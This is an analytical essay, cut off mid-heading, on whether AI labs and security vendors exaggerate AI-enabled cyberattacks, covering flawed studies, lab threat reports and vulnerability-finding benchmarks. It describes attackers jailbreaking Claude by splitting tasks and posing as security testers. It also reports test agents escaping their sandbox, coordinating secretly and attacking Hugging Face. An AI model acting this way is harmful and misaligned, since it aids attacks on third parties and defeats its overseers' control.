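# Is the AI-enabled cyber threat overhyped by AI labs and security vendors?

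## What "overhyped" means, and four test cases

An AI-enabled cyberattack is one in which the attacker uses artificial intelligence for some part of the work, such as writing deceptive emails or malicious code, or searching a network for weak points. The subject drew wide attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the language models behind it can write both prose and code. Since then, AI companies and security vendors (firms that sell protection against attacks) have warned that AI is making attacks faster, cheaper and more dangerous. Some people who investigate attacks for a living call many of these warnings marketing.

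Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins are two of the best-known of these critics. Beaumont, a British researcher who once worked in threat intelligence at Microsoft, writes a widely read security blog. In late 2025 he began a series there called CyberSlop, his word for baseless claims about AI threats that trusted institutions make for profit. Hutchins became famous in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, ransomware (malicious software that locks victims' files until they pay) that was spreading around the world by itself. He now works for Expel, a company that monitors its customers' networks for intruders. In *AI malware*, an article on Expel's blog, Scholes (2026) credits him with more than 15 years of writing and taking apart malicious software.

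Security vendors gain from alarm because frightened customers buy defences. The AI companies' interest is less obvious, because firms do not usually advertise that their product is dangerous. Sean Lawson, who studies the rhetoric of the American cybersecurity debate, suggests one explanation in *The Day After 2* (2026). He was responding to a report by the news site Axios that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a catastrophe. The companies thought a cyberattack was the most likely form, expected it within 6 to 12 months, and were "racing to educate members of Congress" about it. Lawson grants that planning ahead is sensible, but he argues that such exercises, like corporate threat reports and product evaluations, can also serve as marketing, in this case to lawmakers. The linguist Emily Bender argues instead that the warnings draw attention away from harm the companies are already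 doing. In a BBC article summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called them part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make a claim false. The firms that profit from alarm often have the best view of the danger, because AI companies can see what attackers type into their models and security vendors see the break-ins. The sceptics have interests too. Expel sells detection, and Scholes says that detection based on what a program does, instead of what its code looks like, already copes with AI-written malware. That may well be right, but Expel benefits if customers believe it.

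### Four claims in one phrase

"The AI cyber threat" covers at least four claims, and people who argue about whether it is overhyped are often arguing about different ones.

A *capability claim* is about what an AI model can do in a test or in expert hands, such as finding a vulnerability (a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use) or writing an exploit (code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage). A well-run experiment can settle such a claim. A *use claim* is about whether real attackers are using AI, and for which parts of their work. The evidence for it has to come from actual attacks or from the attackers' accounts with AI companies.

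An *effect claim* is the stronger claim that AI makes attacks more numerous, more successful or more harmful than they would be without it. This is the hardest of the four to prove, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. A *forecast* is a claim about what AI-enabled attacks will do in the future. A forecast with neither a date nor a measure cannot be proved wrong.

None of these claims follows from another. A model may write a working exploit in a laboratory while criminals keep guessing passwords because that works. Criminals may also use AI every day and do no more damage than before. Hutchins makes a similar point about malware in his interview with Scholes. He says volume was never the problem, since attackers already controlled networks of hundreds of thousands or even millions of hijacked computers before AI. This is an argument against an effect claim, but not against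 the use claim. Scholes, drawing on Hutchins and his colleague Aaron Walton, reports that attackers do use AI to write malware faster and to produce deceptive emails in bulk.

*Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as larger, newer or better established than the evidence supports. The four claims are separate, so one person can inflate a danger and underrate it at the same time. They might exaggerate use by citing a laboratory result as proof that criminals have the same capability, and underrate capability by citing clumsy criminals as proof that the models are weak. Scholes's summary, that AI has lowered the floor for attackers without raising the ceiling, also combines separate claims. The floor concerns how many people can attack and how cheaply, the ceiling concerns what the best attackers can do, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

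### The paper that found AI in 80 percent of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, reported that attackers who used AI were responsible for 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware incidents, or 80.83 percent. The executive summary and subtitle changed this to a claim that AI "drives" 80 percent of ransomware attacks. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management. The other two, one of whom was a co-founder of the company, worked at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

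Siegel and colleagues listed eight criminal gangs that they regarded as users of AI and counted every attack by those gangs: 815 by LockBit, 548 by RansomHub, 314 by Akira, and so on down to 74 by FunkSec. The eight figures add up to exactly 2,272. A LockBit attack therefore counted as an AI attack whether or not anyone involved had used an AI tool.

The evidence that the gangs used AI is thin. The footnotes for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta cite the US government's general advisories on each gang. The Akira footnote cites an article whose headline describes the gang as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, a forecast used as evidence about the year before. Only the FunkSec footnote cites a study whose title connects the gang with AI in the present tense, and even that title includes the word "alleged". FunkSec's 74 attacks make up 2.6 percent of the total.

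Siegel and colleagues also seem to have mislabelled the total. They present 2,811 as the number of ransomware incidents recorded in 2023 and 2024, but that is exactly the sum of the 2024 column in their later table of ten gangs. The total therefore seems to cover only those gangs in a single year, and the 80 percent is the share attributed to eight of them. The other two, Play and Medusa, are not on the paper's list of attackers who use AI. Yet the table's heading describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100 percent.

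Labelling attackers instead of attacks can greatly inflate the share attributed to AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose that three gangs carry out 100 attacks in a year, with 50 by Anvil, 30 by Birch and 20 by Cobalt. Anvil has a chatbot tidy the English of its ransom note in four attacks, Birch uses one once to write a deceptive email, and Cobalt never uses one. AI then played some part in 5 of the 100 attacks. If the gangs are labelled instead, every attack by Anvil and Birch counts, and the total rises to 80, sixteen times as many, although the attacks are the same. The method also relabels past attacks. If Cobalt's members try a chatbot on the last day of December, their 20 attacks since January all become AI attacks, and the share reaches 100 percent. Even the correct figure of 5 percent would support only a use claim, because AI had no effect if the victims would have paid after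 reading a badly spelled note.

The paper's examples are worse than its count. Siegel and colleagues describe WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as AI-powered attacks that spread by themselves. Both did, but by following fixed instructions written by human programmers. Siegel and colleagues also credit Emotet, a program that criminals used to deliver other malware, with "AI-like features", by which they mean guessing weak passwords and scanning for badly configured systems. Ordinary software had done both for decades. Emotet dates from 2014, and police seized its servers in January 2021. The paper's other examples of AI-powered ransomware include Maze, REvil and Conti, whose gangs had all broken up before ChatGPT existed. These examples confuse AI with automation. If every program that acts without a person at the keyboard counted as AI, nearly all malware ever written would qualify,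 and the figure would be higher than 80 percent.

Hutchins told Scholes that "not a single claim in this report is factual". That is a little too strong, given FunkSec, but on WannaCry he is plainly right. (Scholes's article dates the first generative AI model to November 2022. That was the launch of ChatGPT; OpenAI's first GPT model came out in 2018, which is still too late for WannaCry.)

Beaumont opened his CyberSlop series with this paper. Besides pointing out its errors, he alleged ties between MIT and Safe Security's advisory board that the authors had not disclosed. The title page identifies two authors as Safe Security employees but lists only MIT posts for the MIT authors. MIT Sloan took the paper off its website in early November 2025 and said an updated version would follow. By then, according to Scholes, executives who had read only the headline had used the paper to justify security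 spending. Calling the paper "withdrawn" may overstate what happened, because in mid-November a copy with the 80 percent figure intact was on the website of MIT's cybersecurity group.

If Beaumont is right about the advisory-board ties, they help to explain why nobody caught the mistakes. But the sums refute the paper with or without those ties.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 ESET, a Slovak security vendor, announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sent written instructions to a freely available language model, which wrote new malicious code each time, whereas ordinary ransomware carries its code ready-made. ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for scanning. Much of the coverage led with the word "first", although ESET's researchers said from the start that the program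 looked like a proof of concept and that they had not seen it in a real attack.

Within days, the New York University engineers who made the program came forward. They had built it to study whether a language model could run a ransomware attack, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET added this information to its announcement.

The prototype showed that a language model could compose the steps of such an attack under laboratory conditions, so the story was true as a capability claim. But no criminal had used the program on anyone, so it had no basis as a use claim. Readers would almost automatically take "AI-powered ransomware" to mean real attacks, because people normally hear of a new kind of ransomware after it has harmed someone. A file on VirusTotal is weak evidence of an attack, since researchers upload their own experiments there, as these researchers did.

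ESET handled its claim much better than MIT and Safe Security handled theirs, because it hedged and quickly corrected the record. The correction made it easy to mistake PromptLock for a hoax, but the program was harmless because academics wrote it, not because it failed to work.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

Two years earlier, in the summer of 2023, sellers on criminal forums began advertising WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots for hire that would supposedly answer requests ChatGPT refused. Security vendors wrote about them, and the press picked up the names. The names were effective because "GPT" associated the products with OpenAI's well-known models, while "Worm" and "Fraud" made them sound dangerous.

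Scholes describes WormGPT as an openly available language model with an added instruction to help people do malicious things. Hutchins, who has also tested how well language models write malware, compared using it to "trying to paint your house with a toothbrush". Removing a model's refusals lets it answer more requests but doesn't make it more skilled, and the model underneath WormGPT was by most accounts older and weaker than ChatGPT. In Hutchins's view, criminals lack the money and researchers to build a capable specialised model. He thinks that states have both and "probably already have something". This is a guess, though a reasonable one, and it means that he doubts WormGPT while holding a fairly alarming view of what states can do.

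Buyers on criminal forums cannot inspect the goods, so a seller's advertisement deserves at least as much suspicion as a vendor's brochure. Research on these forums also helps explain why a product like WormGPT might attract buyers and still change little. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a 2020 study by the criminologist Ben Collier and colleagues, drew on interviews and on posts from forums and chat channels. It found that much of the cybercrime economy had become a service trade, in which the daily work is keeping servers running and answering customers' complaints. Many of those customers rent tools that already work, so a chatbot that writes poor malware has to compete with good malware that is already for sale. Hutchins says that working versions of malware that rewrites its own code to escape detection have long been on the market, so attackers have little reason to switch to a worse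 one just because it uses AI.

Collier and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT, so their study explains the market but cannot measure how far AI has entered it. Forums also give only a partial view, because the most skilled groups have little reason to discuss their methods where researchers can read them.

### The supermarket fridges

In the next incident, which did not involve labs or vendors, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of about 700 French food retail sites on the night of 11 October 2026 and changed the defrosting settings. Stock spoiled, and fires broke out in at least 15 cases, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team.

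Eleven days later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, published a post about AI agents and American banks. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. Marcus listed the French attack among recent events and wrote that it "may have been facilitated by agents". Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, followed the link Marcus gave as support and found a Wikipedia article that didn't mention AI agents. Politico had already looked into the question, and its experts thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices that didn't need to be on the internet.

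Marcus was not alone. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether AI had played a part, and quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, an engineering professor. Chandrasekaran said an AI lab's experiment might have caused the attack, and that people should "absolutely expect" more such attacks because of AI.

Lawson finds in these texts several habits from thirty years of warnings about cyber catastrophe. One is conflation. Marcus's list combines attacks that involved AI, attacks that did not, deepfakes, and even AI's effects on education, so that they look like a single large threat. Another is strategic ambiguity. "May have been facilitated by agents" is a use claim that nobody can refute, and it leaves readers to supply the conclusion. A third, which Lawson calls appropriation, is attaching the fear caused by a real event to something else, in this case a forecast about AI. Presenting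 that forecast as a certainty is what he calls determinism. He is perhaps a little hard on the Associated Press, whose reporters did say that they did not know. But their article on spoiled food ends with a paragraph about runaway lab experiments, and readers will probably remember that rather than the hedge.

The day before Marcus's post, Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, told a Senate committee that the attackers had used no advanced technique. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports that anyone could reach the controllers directly from the internet, with no firewall and only weak passwords protecting them. Strubel's agency had been advising against this since 2014. On 9 November France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Poireault's (2026) *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* reports that investigators had found internet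 addresses that led to Iran, words in Farsi, and methods that matched the unit's earlier campaigns. According to CERT-FR, the same unit had claimed responsibility for a campaign in March and April that hit refrigeration equipment in Israel. This evidence doesn't rule out that somebody used a chatbot in the preparations, but the attack can be explained without AI.

The case also shows how the MIT and Safe Security method would classify a new event. The Iranian unit claims some of its attacks under the name CyberAv3ngers, which is on Siegel and colleagues' list of AI-using attackers. They had some grounds for including it, since OpenAI had reported in 2024 that the group used ChatGPT. But because the method counts by attacker, it would classify the fridge hack as an AI attack even if no one had examined the fridges.

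A critic of the industry, a news agency and an academic exaggerated AI's part in this story, and none of them had a security product to sell. The danger was still real. The French government called the attack the first cyber campaign carried out on its territory purely for sabotage, and weak passwords were enough to make it work. Lawson had remarked on 14 October, before anyone had officially named the culprit, that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in its war with the United States. That may still be true of the war as a whole.

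## What AI labs report about misuse, and why critics doubt it

AI labs publish threat reports describing how attackers have misused their models. Each lab relies mainly on records from its own users' accounts, which show what a user typed, what the model answered, and when the account was active. The lab sees more when a user runs an AI agent, because the result of each step goes back to the model before the next step begins. For example, if an agent sorts stolen files for an attacker, the files' contents pass through the lab's servers.

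An AI lab cannot see inside a victim's network. It also does not know what attackers who use its model do with a rival's model, or with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its records are therefore good evidence that attackers used its model, but much weaker evidence of what effect that use had.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study, reports that the most common use was making offensive tools such as malware, in 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560. The sample is large, but it includes only people Anthropic caught. The share among all misusers may be lower, because a request for malware is easier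 to notice than a request for help with a polite email that happens to be a fraud. The figure also doesn't show what proportion of the world's cyberattacks involve AI.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, caused more argument than any other threat report. In mid-September, Anthropic had detected a group misusing Claude Code, its programming agent. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. In a passage of its web summary reprinted in Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "without substantial human intervention".

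The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give a number or name any victims. Press reports both overstated and understated the group's success. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* began by saying that Anthropic had reported at least 30 breaches, while heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said that the attack had ultimately failed.

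The attackers had built a framework around Claude. A person entered a target, and the framework split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, gave them to several copies of Claude and combined the results. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People had to approve moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what to take. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

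Claude's results were often wrong. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Most headlines used another of Anthropic's figures, that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. This is a share of the "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of an attack once a person has chosen the target. Anthropic says it looked at the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it does not show the calculation. The figure doesn't seem to be a share of time. In one example from the report, Claude spends 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spends 2 to 6 hours in a database and a person spends 5 to 20 minutes. If Claude's shortest times are paired with the person's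 shortest, and longest with longest, the human share of the time is about 3 to 5 percent, well below the 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" that Anthropic attributes to people.

The figure also leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers spend 400 hours building a framework, and that each campaign then takes 100 hours of work, 85 of them done by the model. The model does 85 percent of the first campaign but only 17 percent of all the work up to that point (85 of 500 hours). After ten campaigns, it has done 850 of 1,400 hours, or 61 percent. The building work matters less each time someone reuses the framework, and less still to anyone who gets it for free.

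Anthropic first claimed thousands of requests per second in its web summary, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The executive summary of the full report still refers to "physically impossible request rates". Several requests per second is too fast for a person at a keyboard, but any simple script can do it. The rate is evidence of automation, but it doesn't show how much of the judgement came from the model.

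### What the critics objected to

The report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as addresses and file fingerprints) that let other people check for an attack. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," Beaumont wrote. A security specialist who goes by djnn, quoted by The Stack, complained that Anthropic had not even named the tools the attackers used. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. People outside those organisations still have no way to check for the attack.

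Anthropic could have published indicators from GTG-1002, as the security firm Volexity did in October 2025 for another group with suspected links to China, which it believed was using language models. Unlike Anthropic, Volexity could see the attacks but had to infer the use of AI from signs such as the campaign's tempo and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic's indicators would have helped outsiders confirm the break-ins, but not the 80 to 90 percent figure, because the evidence for that is in Anthropic's own logs.

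Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees about the tools, saying that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software for security testing. Ars Technica reported that many researchers compare AI with Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been around for decades without making attacks much more severe. The best reply is that AI is dangerous because it saves labour. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. In an op-ed summarised in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn argues that the layers of defence networks rely on may fail against attackers who adapt at scale, even if their tools are old.

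Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report a "marketing stunt". In a post that The Stack quoted, he also complained that most organisations cannot even stop people choosing terrible passwords, and that attackers still do them serious damage with simple scripts. He meant that worrying about AI is a distraction. But if simple attacks work so well, AI that can do the work cheaply is useful to attackers.

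Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the model had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. He asked why models give attackers what they want "90% of the time" while everyone else gets flattery, refusals and hallucinations. He misread the figure, which is a share of the work, not a success rate, and GTG-1002 got hallucinations too. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made the better objection that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks AI sped up and which ones standard tools would have done anyway. Anthropic's report doesn't settle that. Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", a more modest description than the one on the company's website.

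Ars Technica questioned the value of autonomy when so few of the attacks succeeded. The question is fair, but answering it requires knowing how often human teams break into similar targets, and nobody has supplied that figure. A low success rate also matters less if each attempt costs little.

The attribution to China also rests on Anthropic's word. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese groups, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off. He said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and guessed that the hackers wanted the publicity. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic calls the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which is slightly weaker than its 2025 wording.

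Some later accounts made the story seem more authoritative but added no independent evidence. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, for example, calls the operation a major escalation, but it starts from Anthropic's announcement. Independent confirmation would have to come from a victim, or from a government or security firm that had examined one of the breached networks. Until then, Anthropic's account of the campaign remains a detailed and plausible claim of AI use from a single source.

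### More to check in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) is a considerable improvement. Its longest espionage case concerns a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. Anthropic names the group's malware, includes a section for indicators of compromise, and notes that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks took place, while the information about AI's role in them comes from Anthropic's logs. The Associated Press, in a story on WDBO, reports that Anthropic also printed snippets of malicious code and of the attackers' prompts.

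The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic was again saying things "that cannot be verified". That was largely true of the 2025 report but is much less true of this one.

Some of Anthropic's conclusions go further than its evidence. It writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but Midnight Blizzard is about as sophisticated as attackers get. The cases about criminals support the claim better. In one, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, spanning over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic also says that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", because GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Two sentences later, Anthropic qualifies this by saying the advantage exists "at least in theory".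 Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so they cannot show what misuse is usually like.

News coverage again made the numbers sound worse. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the Russian campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count covers organisations the group targeted in planning and reconnaissance as well as in live operations.

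The report's most worrying claim is that the method used in 2025 has spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. Anthropic also says that public software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. This software, known as an agentic offensive framework, lets AI agents run security tests against a network, and criminals can use it as easily as authorised testers can. If Anthropic is right, attackers can now download much of what Klein had called the hardest part.

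### Did the labs' tone change with the evidence?

The labs' early reports described AI as only a limited help to attackers. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described five state-linked groups, from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, that had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI said its models gave such users only limited, incremental help beyond what ordinary tools offered. Microsoft said it had not identified any significant attack that used the models it was monitoring. In January 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group similarly concluded that attackers using its Gemini models were becoming more productive but had not developed new capabilities.

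In November 2025 Google said that things had changed, describing malware that consults a language model while it is running. It reported that Russian military hackers had used one such program against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported the same program in July under a different name, which gave Google's account outside support. Other examples on Google's list were still experiments. By September 2026, researchers at both Google and Anthropic were describing state hackers and criminals who used swarms of agents to automate attacks, according to *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026).

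Commercial motives alone can't explain this shift, because the labs also wanted customers and favorable laws in 2024, when they were playing down the danger. The misuse they describe also changed roughly as one would expect as models improved. Models first answered attackers' questions, then wrote code for them, and later carried out whole sequences of steps. Better detection may account for some of the increase, since a lab that hires more investigators will find more misuse even if attackers do nothing new.

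Tone varies between labs as well as over time. In October 2025 OpenAI reported attackers using its models to make prototypes typical of "low-to-mid maturity malware". A month later Anthropic announced "a fundamental shift". Both could be accurate, since the companies were watching different users, but the two reports give very different impressions of the threat. In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories published an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The letter's warning is a forecast, which reports of past misuse can make more plausible but cannot prove.

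### LeCun's charge of regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy, who had taken the GTG-1002 report seriously, that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning people who want to bend regulation to their own benefit. LeCun said Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had an interest in the matter too, because it had released many models for anyone to download.

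The charge holds only if the study was dubious, Anthropic wants rules that would cripple open models, it published the study to get those rules, and this kind of alarm benefits the company.

Critics can fairly call the evidence Anthropic released in 2025 "dubious", because outsiders could check so little of it. There is less reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since a company inventing a frightening story would probably not have mentioned that its model made up passwords and that most of the attacks failed.

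Anthropic wants regulation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic CEO Calls for Binding AI Safety Rules*, he proposes outside safety audits for models above a threshold of computing power, and government authority to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Anthropic has also proposed a regulatory framework that lists offensive cyber operations among its priority risks. The audits would cover Anthropic's own models and should spare small open ones. The rules would be harder on large open models, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. LeCun therefore has a point about the burden on open models, though "out of existence" is an exaggeration.

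The evidence for the motive is weak. GTG-1002 used Claude, a closed model, and Anthropic did not ask for limits on open models in its report. It did take the case to Congress. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) quotes testimony for a House hearing that December, which presented the campaign as "the first indicator of a future" in which models may help attackers despite strong safeguards. But the report itself reads more like advertising than lobbying, since Anthropic calls Claude's abilities "crucial for cyber defense" and urges security teams to experiment with AI. A better argument against open models came ten months later, when Klein said that some attackers had switched to them after running into Claude's safeguards.

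It is also doubtful that raising alarm benefits Anthropic. The US government cracked down on the company in June 2026. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security experts feared AI companies might remove abilities defenders rely on if they expected punishment for models that can identify vulnerabilities. The crackdown shows that a company that warns Washington about its own technology cannot control the response. It does not disprove that Anthropic acted out of self-interest in 2025, since the company could have hoped for a better response then.

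### Amodei's botnet

On 12 September 2026, two days after the second threat report, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The swarm that Anthropic's CEO had in mind was a different danger from GTG-1002 because it would not need a criminal or a government behind it. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes the incident that prompted his essay. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities, with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates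 AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had improvised a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Roughly 700 joined the attack, and some risked their own test scores to run experiments that might help the others.

Amodei concludes from this that agents can already organise an attack nobody asked for. The Hugging Face attack did no catastrophic harm, but capabilities are growing fast, so a later swarm with the same tendencies could do far more damage. He wants the industry to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to what its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised the same access.

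Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's warning "is not a credible warning". According to *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into so many systems, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape the police. Martin had mocked warnings of this type ten days earlier in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (Martin, 2026; FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt), where he noted that nobody with cybersecurity expertise had contributed to METR's investigation. That is a serious gap if the investigation is to support a forecast about botnets, because METR's researchers can establish how the agents cooperated, but judging how far a botnet can spread requires experience in fighting them.

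Other experts gave technical reasons for doubt. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the internet has too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an AI swarm needs expensive computing power, while an ordinary botnet costs little to run. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point about the related warning that models would copy themselves across the internet. He said the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers.

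The cost of computing is a weaker objection than it looks, because a swarm could stay in a lab's data centre and hijack ordinary devices with small conventional programs. Those programs might keep running after the lab shut the swarm down. Criminals have built large botnets without any AI, so it is easy to imagine agents building a very large one. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin about another route, in which agents compromise a few widely used software providers and reach everyone else through them. Madduluri's employer sells protection, but he explains how the attack would work, and it would require taking over much less than the entire internet.

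Martin is right that Amodei left out the mechanism. The forecast is also hard to test, despite its date, because Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover. If September 2027 passes without one, he can say that a swarm was capable of it but nobody released one. A forecast that named a number of hijacked devices, or a test that a swarm would have to pass by then, could be proven wrong.

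## Whether AI can find and exploit software flaws

Amodei's swarm would need a way into many systems. Attackers can enter some with stolen or guessed passwords and others through vulnerabilities. Breaking in through a vulnerability takes four steps: spotting a possible flaw in the code, confirming that it is real and that an attacker could reach it, writing an exploit, and using the exploit to get into a network whose other defences may stop the attack. AI models became good at these steps at different times, so the claim that AI "can hack" may be true of only some of them.

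### Results from 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 a group led by Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, tested an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them, or 87 percent, while every other model the group tried exploited none. But the agent had a public description of each flaw, and without the descriptions it exploited only one. Critics, including the security researcher Chris Rohlf, added that exploits for most of these flaws were already on the web, which the agent could search. The experiment tested only the third step, and may have partly measured the agent's ability to look up existing exploits. In 2025 Kang's group published a stricter test with 40 serious flaws in web applications, and the best agent exploited up to 13 percent of them.

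Google's Big Sleep agent worked on the first two steps for flaws that nobody had yet described. In autumn 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google had pointed the agent at recent code changes, which narrowed the search.

In June 2025 XBOW, a start-up whose agent tests websites, reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The leaderboard ranks people by reputation points, which they earn mainly for reports that companies accept, so it rewards volume as well as skill. XBOW had submitted about 1,060 reports, all checked by its staff first. When it announced the result, companies had fixed 130 of the problems and confirmed another 303. The ranking was evidence that the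 agent could find many real flaws cheaply, but it didn't show that the agent was a better hacker than the people ranked below it.

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge that August, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Those 18 are the better evidence, because a planted flaw may be easier to recognise than one that programmers left by accident.

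### How many reports a person must read

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published an unusually careful account of using o3, an OpenAI model, on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He gave o3 the relevant code, about 3,300 lines, and asked it to look for flaws of that type 100 times. It found the known flaw in 8 runs and reported nothing wrong in 66. It also produced 28 false reports. (The figures add up to 102, perhaps because one run can produce more than one report.)

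Eight of the 36 reports were true, so a person would have to read an average of 4.5 reports for each true one. Runs that reported nothing are left out of this figure because they take no time to read.

That is a manageable amount of reading, but Heelan had chosen code that he knew contained a flaw. When he gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the same flaw in only 1 run out of 100. But the other reports included a second flaw that he had not known about, now publicly listed as CVE-2025-37899. Heelan confirmed it himself, and o3 did not write an exploit for it. He concluded that such models could make expert researchers much more efficient but would not replace them.

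Volunteers who maintain popular programs have to read whatever reports strangers send, unlike an expert who runs the model and can decide how many to read.

### curl

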